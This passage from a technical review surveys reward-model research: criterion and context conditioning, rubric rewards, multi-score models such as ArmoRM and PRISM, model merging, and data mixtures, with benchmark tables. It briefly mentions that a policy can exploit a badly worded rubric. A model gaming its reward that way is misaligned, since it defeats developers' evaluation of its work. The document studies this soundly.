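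The criterion has to change how much each feature of the answer counts. If it only raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, the change cancels out in d. In the small model where the score was a times correctness plus b times length, a and b would have to depend on c. For criteria in the training data, the reward model can learn separate weights for each criterion prompt and treat the prompt only as a label. For an unseen criterion, it has to get the weights from the meaning of the words.

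To test this ability, researchers need to know how well a model would score without seeing the criterion. If the same answer is better under almost any criterion, a model can score well while ignoring the one it is given.

### Misjudging the answers or guessing the wrong context

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that annotators can agree on as few as 65% of comparisons. This is partly because they lack information. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and an annotator who doesn't know has to assume something. Pitis and colleagues call this missing information the context, which can be a criterion, a description of the situation or a profile of the user.

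They then split a reward model's error into two parts. For one prompt and two answers, let

- Δ(z) be the true score gap between the answers in context z
- D(z) be the reward model's gap in that context
- p(z) be the probability that the prompt came from context z
- q(z) be the probability that the reward model gives to context z

The true overall gap is the average over contexts, Σ p(z)Δ(z), and the model's is Σ q(z)D(z). Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)D(z) gives

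Σ p(z)Δ(z) − Σ q(z)D(z) = Σ p(z)[Δ(z) − D(z)] + Σ D(z)[p(z) − q(z)]

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

|error| ≤ Σ p(z)|Δ(z) − D(z)| + Σ |D(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|

The first term measures how inaccurately the model judges the answers when it is given the context. The second measures how inaccurately it infers the context, and a wrong inference adds more error where the model's score gap is large.

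Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and the true gap is +2 in the first and −2 in the second, so the overall gap is 0. If a reward model predicts gaps of +1.5 and −1.5 but gives the first context a probability of 0.8, its overall gap is +0.9. The first term of the bound is 0.5 and the second is 0.9. If the user states the context, the second term disappears, leaving an error of 0.5.

The bound doesn't show which term is larger in practice. It also assumes that the right overall score is an average over contexts, and Pitis and colleagues note that ordinary training on preference pairs doesn't compute that average. More detailed contexts only move the difficulty from one term to the other. In the extreme case, where the context names the preferred answer, judging is trivial but guessing the context is as hard as writing the answer.

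### Pairs in which the preference reverses

Pitis and colleagues knew of no open dataset in which preferences depended strongly on context, so they built one called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). For each prompt, taken from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two answers, with each answer better under a different criterion. Both answers had to be good, and the criteria had to be independent, not opposites. GPT-4 Turbo then rejected any results that broke these rules. For each remaining criterion, it wrote a scenario that implies the criterion without stating it.

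In one example, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion is the use of verified nutritional facts and historical data, and its matching scenario is a student writing for a nutrition class. The second criterion is attention to the economic impact on the food industry, and its scenario is a student preparing for a business competition. One answer mentions vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The other covers sales, customer choice and supply chains.

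The dataset has 10,167 such pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common. The researchers judged 100 test items from each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels.

They tested several existing models and one of their own, Mistral CARM, which they made by training an existing scalar reward model, Mistral RM, on RPR and UltraFeedback. They also had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the test pairs according to five user profiles, each a paragraph about one person's tastes. The figures are pairwise accuracy in percent:

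| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 80.3 |

Without context, every model scores close to chance, so nearly all the above-chance accuracy in the other columns comes from using the context. Even Mistral RM, which had no training with criterion prompts, scores 86.7% when the criterion is explicit. Accuracy falls when the context only implies the criterion, and it is lowest for profiles, which have to cover every kind of request.

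However, RPR is an easy test, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge. They chose clear-cut examples to keep the labels reliable. In the pizza example, only one answer mentions nutrition, so a model could pick the right answer by looking for words related to the criterion.

They also tried two criteria that no ordinary user would set. One described a game of nonsense in which ratings should be random, and the other asked for bad examples, so worse answers should be rated higher. On 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, Mistral RM agreed with the voters on 77.6% of pairs when it had no context. A model that fully applied the bad-example criterion should agree on about 22%. Given that criterion, Mistral RM still agreed on 64.8%, Mistral CARM on 51.8% and GPT-4 Turbo on 39.3%. Mistral CARM had learned from pairs of good answers that differed in emphasis,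 and it only partly generalised to a criterion that favours worse answers.

### Which training data teaches a model to use the criterion

Pitis and colleagues trained Mistral RM on four different training sets and compared the results. One source of training data was the Preference Collection, whose pairs come with a criterion that rarely changes which answer is better. On its companion test, Preference Bench, Mistral RM scores 89.4% without the criterion and only 91.5% with it. Another source was the Multifaceted Collection, which gives several system prompts for the same request, so the best answer changes with the prompt. An asterisk marks results where the training set included data from the same source as the test.

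| Added training data | Pairs | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Preference Bench | Multifaceted Bench | Chatbot Arena with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 91.5 | 67.9 | 85.9 |
| Preference Collection | 40,000 | 90.8 | 79.8 | 97.6* | 64.1 | 86.1 |
| Preference Collection, Multifaceted, UltraFeedback | 40,000 | 93.1 | 86.1 | 96.1* | 84.7* | 88.3 |
| RPR, UltraFeedback | 33,667 | 98.5* | 96.2* | 91.9 | 78.7 | 90.9 |
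| All of these | 60,333 | 98.3* | 96.2* | 96.5* | 86.3* | 92.1 |

Multifaceted Bench gives the clearest comparison between the Preference Collection and RPR, because neither set contains data from the benchmark. Training on RPR with UltraFeedback raised accuracy there by 11 points. Training on the Preference Collection lowered it by 4, a drop close to the margin of error for a test with 918 pairs. Transfer also works in the other direction. Adding the Multifaceted Collection to the Preference Collection improved results on RPR scenarios by 6 points.

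This is probably because a model can fit the Preference Collection without using the criterion. That isn't possible with the RPR training set, because Pitis and colleagues picked one of the two criteria at random for each pair, so a model that ignores the criterion can only guess the label. Prometheus-2, a model trained on 300,000 examples with criteria, shows the risk of training on data that can be fit without the criterion. On Preference Bench, it agreed with the ordinary label in 71% of pairs even when the prompt requested bad examples.

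### Five criteria that the model already knows

Paul and colleagues used criterion prompts to distinguish the five code criteria within one reward model. During training, 15% of examples had no criterion prompt, 20% had a prompt listing all five criteria, and 65% had a prompt for only one. The model can therefore score code with or without a stated criterion.

They compared this model with one that they trained without any criterion prompts. Both have 8 billion parameters.

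| Model and prompt at test time | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory efficiency | Readability | Security | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without criterion prompts | 90.6 | 80.8 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 91.9 | 87.9 |
| Full model, all criteria listed | 90.9 | 81.1 | 92.0 | 82.5 | 91.4 | 88.2 |
| Full model, relevant criterion only | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |

Training with criterion prompts made almost no difference when the test prompt listed all five criteria. Naming the relevant criterion added 1.6 points overall, with the largest gain for readability (3.5 points) and none for memory efficiency.

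The gain is small partly because Paul and colleagues chose pairs that differ on a single criterion, so the better version is usually preferred whichever criterion the prompt names. A model that isn't given the criterion already scores 87.9%, compared with about 50% on RPR. Pairs in which two criteria conflict would be a better test of criterion prompts.

The model had also seen all five criteria in training, so five arbitrary code words might have worked as well as the descriptions. These results therefore don't show whether the model could apply a sixth criterion from its description.

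### Principles that were not in the training data

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *RewardAnything*. They wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers, such as a preference for clear language without jargon. They used 150 to train a reward model and kept 50 for a test called RABench. The wording of the test principles was therefore new to the model, but the same people had written them for the same five categories.

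To build RABench, Yu and colleagues had ten language models answer prompts from RewardBench while trying to follow a given principle. Four stronger models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored and ranked the answers by how well they followed it. An algorithm looked for the longest ranking in which at least three of the four judges supported every pairwise order. Two people checked each ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

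RewardAnything is a generative reward model built on Qwen3-8B. It reads the principle, the prompt and all the answers together, reasons in text, and writes a score for each answer and a ranking. Yu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples. The model wrote several evaluations of each example, and training made the better ones more likely. Most of the reward depended on agreement with the judges' scores and ranking, with larger penalties for reversing two answers of very different quality. If the judges' scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers brings a larger penalty than swapping the last two. The rest of the reward was for correct formatting.

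| Model | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (scalar) | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything without principles | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (scalar) | 63.0 |

The version trained and tested without principles still got two thirds of the pairs right. The ten models that wrote the answers differ in ability, and the more capable ones probably both follow principles better and write better answers in general. The principles therefore account for about 14.5 points of RewardAnything's score, and a model can get the other 17 points above guessing without them.

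Three of the top four models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the four judges that produced the labels. RewardAnything learned from the same judges' labels for the training principles, so its lead over Qwen3-8B may come partly from learning how these judges interpret principles. The human check reduces this problem only for rankings that were clearly wrong.

Accuracy depended heavily on the training method. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the labelled evaluations instead of using reinforcement learning, its accuracy fell nine points, to 62.3%. Leaving out the written reasoning at test time reduced RewardAnything's accuracy to 73.9%.

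The wording of a principle also affects the score. RewardAnything scored 82.5% on the hard split of RM-Bench when the principle made accuracy the only goal, and 81.6% when length served only as a tie-breaker. "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" worked worse than the much vaguer "Good responses are preferred". Yu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of rules for balancing the two goals. In this split the wrong answer is also the more detailed one, so each answer meets one of the two goals. The best results came from principles that ranked the goals and stated what to do when they conflict, similar to the ranked guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference.

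Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train a policy with 2,000 prompts and one new safety principle, which was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and not refuse safe requests. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than before, and its refusals of harmful ones were more constructive. The training required no new preference pairs, though this is only one case.

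*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can apply criteria written by people. Three doctoral students wrote criteria for pairs of answers in nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, then labelled which answer was better by each criterion or marked a tie. They discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid and a further 15% because the labels conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs. Jin and colleagues trained their own reward models on 248,000 general pairs and 69,000 pairs for which GPT-4o had written a criterion favouring one answer or the other. They report 73.7% accuracy on pairs without ties and 65.4% when ties were allowed. The best existing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.5% with ties. These scores combine results from several media, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the criteria.

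### Preferences stated in the user's own request

Users rarely write a separate criterion prompt and are more likely to indicate what they want in the request itself. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models' scores reflect such indications, using 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers in different styles. Each style is defined by its levels, from 1 to 5, of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two styles for the same task differ by at least eight levels in total, for example by two levels on four of the scales.

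A language model then read all four answers and wrote a request to suit each one. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", it wrote a request for a precise legal definition to suit the formal, terse answer, and a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop to suit the casual, wordy one. Each request has two paraphrases.

Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations. Each of the four answers is the right choice for one of the four requests, so a model that always ranked them in the same order would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time.

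| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking four answers together | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking four answers together | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |

Different models score best on the two accuracy measures, but the differences between those models are negligible. A model can score 70% on pairs and still often rank answers without regard to the request. Each pair of answers has two requests, one suited to each answer. A model that ranks the same answer higher under both requests gets one of the two right, so to reach 70% overall it must get both right for at least 40% of answer pairs. Skywork could therefore be ranking the same answer higher under both requests for as many as 60% of them.

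Skywork is much more consistent across paraphrases than the large generative models. But consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, since a model whose output didn't depend on the request would be perfectly consistent.

Skywork did worst on reasoning tasks, where it judged 65.9% of pairs correctly, and best on safety, at 73.2%. Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code answers were correct, so the answers in each pair differ only in style. They suggest that these pairs are harder to tell apart because derivations and code leave less room for differences in style.

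RMGAP has limits as a test of criteria given in words. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and the writer of each request had already seen the answer it should favour, so the two may share words or details that a real user's request wouldn't contain. Real users may also care about things outside these five scales, such as cultural background. The preference is also part of the request, so applying it is hard to separate from ordinary instruction following, which many reward models learn from their training pairs. This makes the comparison fair to models not trained on criterion prompts, but their low scores don't show how they would respond to an explicit criterion.

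### When a model has to supply the criteria

If neither the developer nor the user states a criterion, a model can try to infer it. Pitis and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena pairs. Mistral CARM matched 77.2% of user votes without context, and 78.1% when given a likely criterion that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from the prompt and both answers. When GPT-4 Turbo was also shown which answer the user had chosen, the match rose to 90.9%. That last figure is too optimistic because such a criterion can reveal the label, but the gap still suggests that much of the error on ordinary pairs comes from having to guess what the user wanted.

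A profile inferred from a user's past choices can improve a reward model's accuracy, and having more choices to infer from helps further. Mistral CARM's average accuracy across the five user profiles was 52.8% without a profile and 80.3% with the true one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from the user's choices, accuracy was 63.7% with two choices and 76.2% with 32.

Much of the work from 2026 has a model write criteria for each prompt in the form of a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward, which is a weighted sum:

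reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w_K × s_K

Here s₁ is the answer's score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. The methods differ mainly in where the criteria come from. OpenRubrics derives them by contrasting answers, RRD makes coarse rubrics more precise, and OpenRS adapts general principles to the two answers being compared. Rubric-ARM learns to generate rubrics as part of training.

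A generated rubric lets a developer see and correct the model's assumptions. But the rubric is still a guess about what the user wants, and the second term in the bound applies to it. Shan and Shao also warn that a policy can exploit a badly worded rubric, and that criteria may drift if the rubric writer and the policy keep learning from each other.

### Why rubric-following models do badly on the Themis test

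R3 is a family of generative reward models designed to score answers by any written rubric. On the Themis test, which uses five clearly described code criteria, R3-Qwen3-8B scored 43.2%, worse than guessing. LMUnit, a generative model with 72 billion parameters, scored 27.9%.

| Model | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory efficiency | Readability | Security | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
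| R3-Qwen3-8B | 52.9 | 39.9 | 29.1 | 27.2 | 29.4 | 43.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 39.1 | 20.2 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle | 79.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

Because Paul and colleagues scored each program separately, written scores may be too coarse to distinguish similar programs. A model that rates code from 1 to 5 may give two versions of a competent file a 4, while a scalar model's scores rarely tie.

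The results strongly suggest that ties count as errors. LMUnit scored 6.9% on memory efficiency. If it had ranked the worse program higher in the other 93% of pairs, reversing its rankings would make it more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter Themis model, which scores 92.0%. It is far more likely that most of those pairs tied. Ties would also explain why R3 does best on correctness, since a bug is more likely to lower a whole-number score than a slightly less readable layout is.

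The size of the effect depends on how many pairs tied. If R3-Qwen3-8B correctly ranked 75% of the pairs to which it gave different scores, it must have tied on about 42% of all pairs. Half credit for ties would then raise its accuracy from 43% to 64%, which is better than guessing but far below the 80.0% of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

RMGAP also counts ties as errors, and Zhou and Li tried different ways of scoring with the same models:

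| Model | Scoring each answer separately | Ranking four answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.8 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.1 | 69.8 |

Presenting the answers together raised pairwise accuracy on RMGAP by 12 to 15 points. A similar gain would raise R3-Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the Themis test to between 55 and 59%. This estimate is rough because RMGAP covers style in general answers, while the Themis test covers code.

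Ties can also be almost entirely avoided by taking the reward from the probabilities a model gives to particular words. When Zhou and Li did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reached 66.8% on RMGAP, which was better than when it ranked the answers together. Pitis and colleagues did something similar with their Llama 3 models, averaging the ratings from 1 to 7 weighted by their probabilities. They couldn't get these probabilities from GPT-4 Turbo, so they used its written scores and broke ties at random. Scored that way, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with only 73.8% of the profile labels it had produced by comparing answers side by side.

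Side-by-side comparison also causes problems when training a policy. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 judgements, and the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Ranking all the answers in one pass avoids both problems, but the order can depend heavily on how the request is phrased. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same ranking for all three versions of a request in only 1.6% of cases.

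## Should each criterion have its own score?

Developers can have the reward model score each criterion separately and then combine the scores, instead of using a criterion prompt to change what a single score measures. This lets them see and change the trade-offs between criteria, and add some new criteria by changing only the weights. But they have to train the scores together, because merging separately trained models works badly.

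### Scores and weights

A multi-score model gives an answer y to a prompt x several scores, r₁ to r_K, and adds them up with weights that may depend on the prompt:

R(x, y) = w₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + w_K(x) r_K(x, y)

Suppose program A scores 4 for correctness and 2 for readability, while program B scores 3 and 4. The weights decide which one ranks higher:

| Weight on correctness | Weight on readability | Total for A | Total for B |
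|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on correctness is two thirds. But if A had the higher score on both criteria, no positive weights could put B first. And if the two programs had identical scores but one used less memory, they would tie under any weights. Extra weight on readability may be nearly enough to cover a new criterion such as "suitable for beginners", but judging memory use requires information that neither score contains.

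Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, an early example of a reward model that scores each criterion separately, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They froze a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and added a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They fitted this layer by regression, which minimises the squared difference between predicted and recorded ratings. Regression uses information that is lost when ratings are converted into preference pairs, since ratings of 5 and 1 give the same pair label as ratings of 3 and 2.

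A second small network, trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 weights that sum to one. Safety can therefore count for more on a prompt that could lead to a dangerous answer than on a mathematics question. But the weights depend only on the prompt, so two users who send the same prompt get the same weights even if they want different things.

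Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and any positive weighting would have passed this bias on to the total. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

Separate scores also make the model easier to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, lets users examine, for each of ArmoRM's scores, the direction in the model's internal state that raises it. No single direction raises the total for every prompt, because the weights on the scores change with the prompt.

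ArmoRM's 19 scores and learned weights improved its general judgement but not its judgement of code. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX, the model it was built from, though some of this gain may come from the additional training data. On the Themis code test, where Paul and colleagues ran both models, ArmoRM scored 71.8% and FsfairX scored 73.5%. ArmoRM was worse on every criterion except execution efficiency, and almost 10 points worse on memory efficiency.

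### Training on pairs and ratings together

Reliable ratings are much scarcer than preference pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, therefore trained one network on both. Two linear layers read the same internal state. One outputs an overall score and the other predicts the ratings, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

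total loss = average of log(1 + e^(−d)) over pairs + average squared error over rated answers

The pairs and the ratings can come from different answers. Both losses change the shared network, so each can improve the hidden state that the other's output layer uses. To predict correctness and verbosity separately, the network has to represent them separately, which should make the overall score less likely to mix them up. The pairs, in turn, give the network many more examples of better and worse answers than the ratings do.

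Zhang and colleagues support this with two theorems. The first is that the average predicted rating is at least c times the overall score minus a constant, where c is positive if ratings and preferences tend to agree. A higher overall score therefore raises the minimum possible average rating but doesn't guarantee a higher rating, especially if the constant is large. The second is that adding a related task gives more information about the network's weights and so reduces error. This assumes that one setting of the weights is right for both tasks, so it doesn't apply to a network too small to do both well.

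To test the overall score, they trained Gemma 2B on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference collection, with and without about 20,000 rated answers from HelpSteer2. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench come from other sources:

| Training data | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |
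| 400,000 pairs | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

Adding the ratings to 40,000 pairs helped more than adding another 360,000 pairs. The benefit extended to unfamiliar data, but these tests don't separately measure performance on a criterion that was missing from training.

Joint training also improved the predicted ratings. For a model built on Mistral 7B, their average accuracy rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. Part of each gain could come from having more data. A smaller experiment with Llama 3.2 3B avoided this by converting UltraFeedback's own ratings into the pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench still rose, from 52.9 to 56.4 for the overall score and from 50.0 to 56.3 for the ratings, though all four figures are close to chance.

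Joint training also helped when the reward model had to guide a policy on unfamiliar prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained an overall-score model and a ratings model separately and averaged their outputs. In best-of-N sampling with Gemma 2B, the average worked worse than the overall-score model alone, because the ratings model was weak. The jointly trained model did better than either. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the chosen answers.

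### Finding separate scores without criterion labels

Both designs need ratings for each criterion. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, derived separate scores from ordinary preference pairs instead:

1. They ran about 550,000 pairs through a frozen model and recorded its internal state for each answer.
2. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's state from the chosen answer's state.
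3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on.
4. They kept the first 100 directions. An answer's position along each direction is one score.
5. For a new user, they measured each direction's Bradley-Terry loss on a few pairs labelled by that user. A direction's weight is e^(−loss), divided by the sum of these values over all directions.

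If three directions have losses of 0.20, 0.69 and 1.70 on a user's pairs, their weights are about 0.54, 0.33 and 0.12. The model needs no further training.

The first four steps barely use the preference labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers changes the sign of the difference between them but not its size along any direction. The directions therefore mostly describe how answers differ, and the preferences come from the user's examples.

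Luo and colleagues offer a derivation linking the main directions to Bradley-Terry training, but it approximates one minus the logistic function of t as ½ + ct without giving a value for c. The correct value is −¼, and when c is negative, the only solution to their final equation is a vector of zeros. The derivation therefore doesn't support the method, so the evidence for the method is its results.

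They tested it on five categories of criteria from RPR, the dataset in which the better answer depends on the criterion. RPR's prompts come from UltraFeedback, which was also in the training data, so the main novelty was the criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour. The method got five labelled pairs per category:

| Frozen model | One trained score | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
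|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat model | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |

The random column shows the better result where Luo and colleagues tried two kinds of random direction. Principal components did best every time, but for the smallest model, random directions produced 13 of the 19 points gained. Much of the benefit therefore came from the five examples, which the single trained score did not use.

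Gains on RewardBench were smaller, 1 to 8 points with 15 examples per category. Results were unstable with only three examples, probably because three pairs are too few to identify which of 100 directions matter.

Some single directions matched a criterion closely. One direction in the Gemma 2B model ranked 96% of the humour pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the trained score. The researchers chose this direction using the test results, which inflates the figure, but if 100 directions ranked about 80 pairs at random, the best would get only about 64% right.

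### Scores that include their own uncertainty

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also learns several scores from preference pairs without separate ratings for each criterion. This reward model, which is unrelated to Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset of conversations, has eight scoring heads on a frozen language model. Each head outputs a mean score and a standard deviation for every answer, so the total is a mixture of eight bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions instead of one number.

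In the first stage of training, the heads learn from preference pairs. If a head's means differ by m and its standard deviations for the two answers are s₁ and s₂, the probability that the first answer wins is approximately the logistic function of

m / √(1 + (π/8)(s₁² + s₂²))

With m = 1.5, the probability is 0.81 if both standard deviations are 0.3, but only 0.63 if both are 3. A head that ranks a pair wrongly by the same margin can reduce its loss from 1.66 to 0.99 by raising both standard deviations from 0.3 to 3. The larger standard deviations also weaken the pair's effect on the head's mean scores, so different heads can specialise in different kinds of preference.

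The second stage freezes the heads and trains a router, which sets the heads' weights based on the prompt and any stated context. After training, some heads were best at judging factual accuracy and rigour, and others at judging humour and storytelling. Two heads both specialised in complexity and verbosity, so the method doesn't guarantee one head per criterion.

| Test | One Bradley-Terry score | PRISM |
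|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| RPR | 65.9 | 83.2 |
| RewardBench | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| RM-Bench | 68.6 | 72.9 |

The large gain on RPR is weak evidence of generalisation to new criteria, because Zhou and colleagues trained on RPR and gave the context only to the router. RewardBench and RM-Bench are fairer tests of performance on unfamiliar data, and the gains there were 2 and 4 points, respectively. PRISM's average uncertainty was 25% higher on RewardBench than on HelpSteer2, as it should be on unfamiliar data.

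The researchers then used PRISM to train policies on prompts with written rubrics, taken from a dataset PRISM hadn't seen. The policies' win rates rose early and then collapsed when the reward was a single Bradley-Terry score, but stayed stable when it used the full PRISM distribution. The full-distribution version also compared each answer with a baseline answer, so the separate heads may not explain all of the difference. On Arena-Hard, a separate test of chat ability, a Qwen3-4B policy scored 20.2 with the full distribution, 19.2 with a weighted average of the heads' means and 19.1 with the single score.

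### Why merging separate models works badly

The jointly trained designs above share one representation. For code, Paul and colleagues instead merged the weights of their five single-criterion models into one model. The merged model scored 77.1% on their test, compared with 87.9% for one model trained on all the pairs without criterion prompts. The correctness-only model scored 78.6%, so merging in the other four slightly lowered the overall score.

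They attribute this to the Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't fix the scale of the scores. When a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score lowers the loss without changing any ranking. The final scale depends on factors such as training length, the amount of data and label consistency.

When scores are added, their scales can change which response wins. Suppose a correctness model puts program A ahead by 1 and a readability model puts program B ahead by 5. B wins by 4. If the readability model had used a scale one tenth as large, A would win by 0.5, although neither model's rankings would have changed. *ReWorld* (2026), which describes a multi-score reward model for generated video, gives a similar example, with one score ranging from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 1 to 5. To address this, it also applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the weighted sum, so that the scores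 are trained jointly. Ratings also help because they give each score a target value.

Paul and colleagues included a penalty meant to keep scores moderate, but it applies to the sum of a pair's two scores, so scores of 50 and −50 incur no more penalty than 1 and −1. Strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy. PRISM has a related weakness. Its router's loss compares one head's score for the chosen answer with another head's score for the rejected one, but the first stage only compares scores within a head.

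Scale probably isn't the whole explanation. If one model's larger scores had dominated, the merged model should have been about as accurate as that model on that model's criterion. Instead, its accuracy was 7 to 13 points below that of each single-criterion model on that model's criterion. Merging the networks' weights may have damaged what each one had learned.

Even a system that always used the right single-criterion model for each test pair would score 85.4%, 2.5 points below the model trained on everything, because a model trained on one criterion can't learn from the pairs for the others.

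### When new weights are enough

Luo and colleagues' method has the most direct evidence of working on criteria that no score was trained on. It needs a few labelled pairs for each new criterion, whereas a criterion prompt needs none. PRISM's results with new rubrics also suggest that it can handle new criteria, but they are harder to interpret. ArmoRM and joint training have shown gains on new data, but not on a criterion known to be missing from their training.

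New weights are enough when the existing scores already distinguish better answers from worse ones by the new criterion. Humour seems to be such a case, since a single existing direction could judge it well. Memory efficiency may not be, since the Themis models trained on other single criteria judged it much less accurately than the one trained on memory pairs. But training on memory pairs changed the whole network, and nobody has reported whether new weights on existing scores could do as well. A developer could check by fitting the weights to a few dozen labelled pairs and testing them on others. If accuracy stays low as more pairs are added, the model needs to be trained on pairs for that criterion.

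## What happens when the mix of subjects and languages changes?

A reward model may have to score responses in a new subject or language even when the criterion stays the same. Developers often try to prepare it by adding more subjects and languages to the training data. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this with HelpSteer3-Preference by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on different combinations of the dataset's General, STEM, Code and Multilingual subsets. The model trained on all four subsets did worse than models trained on fewer. Differences in what the annotators rewarded probably explain more of the results than the subjects or languages do.

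### One starting model, nine mixtures

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General + STEM + Code ("English") | 79.9 | 73.7 | 66.7 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| All four subsets | 78.5 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
| All except STEM | 77.1 | 70.3 | 61.9 |
| All except Code | 76.6 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| All except General | 77.2 | 70.3 | 61.9 |
| General | 77.1 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
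| STEM | 78.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Code | 73.5 | 72.0 | 54.8 |

The Multilingual subset is about a quarter the size of the other three combined, yet it produced the best RM-Bench score. Adding it to the other three lowered the scores on both tests.

Small differences in this table mean little. The spacing of the JudgeBench scores implies about 350 test pairs, so the gap between 73.7 and 68.9 comes from 17 pairs. Wang and colleagues also chose the learning rate and stopping point separately for each model, and training length ranged from 50 to 433 steps. They report one run per mixture, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs.

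The subject scores don't follow the subjects of the training data closely either. The dataset excludes requests for unsafe content, but every mixture produced a model that ranked 88 to 95% of RM-Bench's safety pairs correctly. The starting model was already a chat assistant, so it had probably learned to recognise a good refusal before this training. The Multilingual model's lead over the English one comes mainly from chat, where it scored 86.2% and the English model scored 75.4%. The English model was about two points better on both mathematics and code.

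### Why training on code didn't help with code

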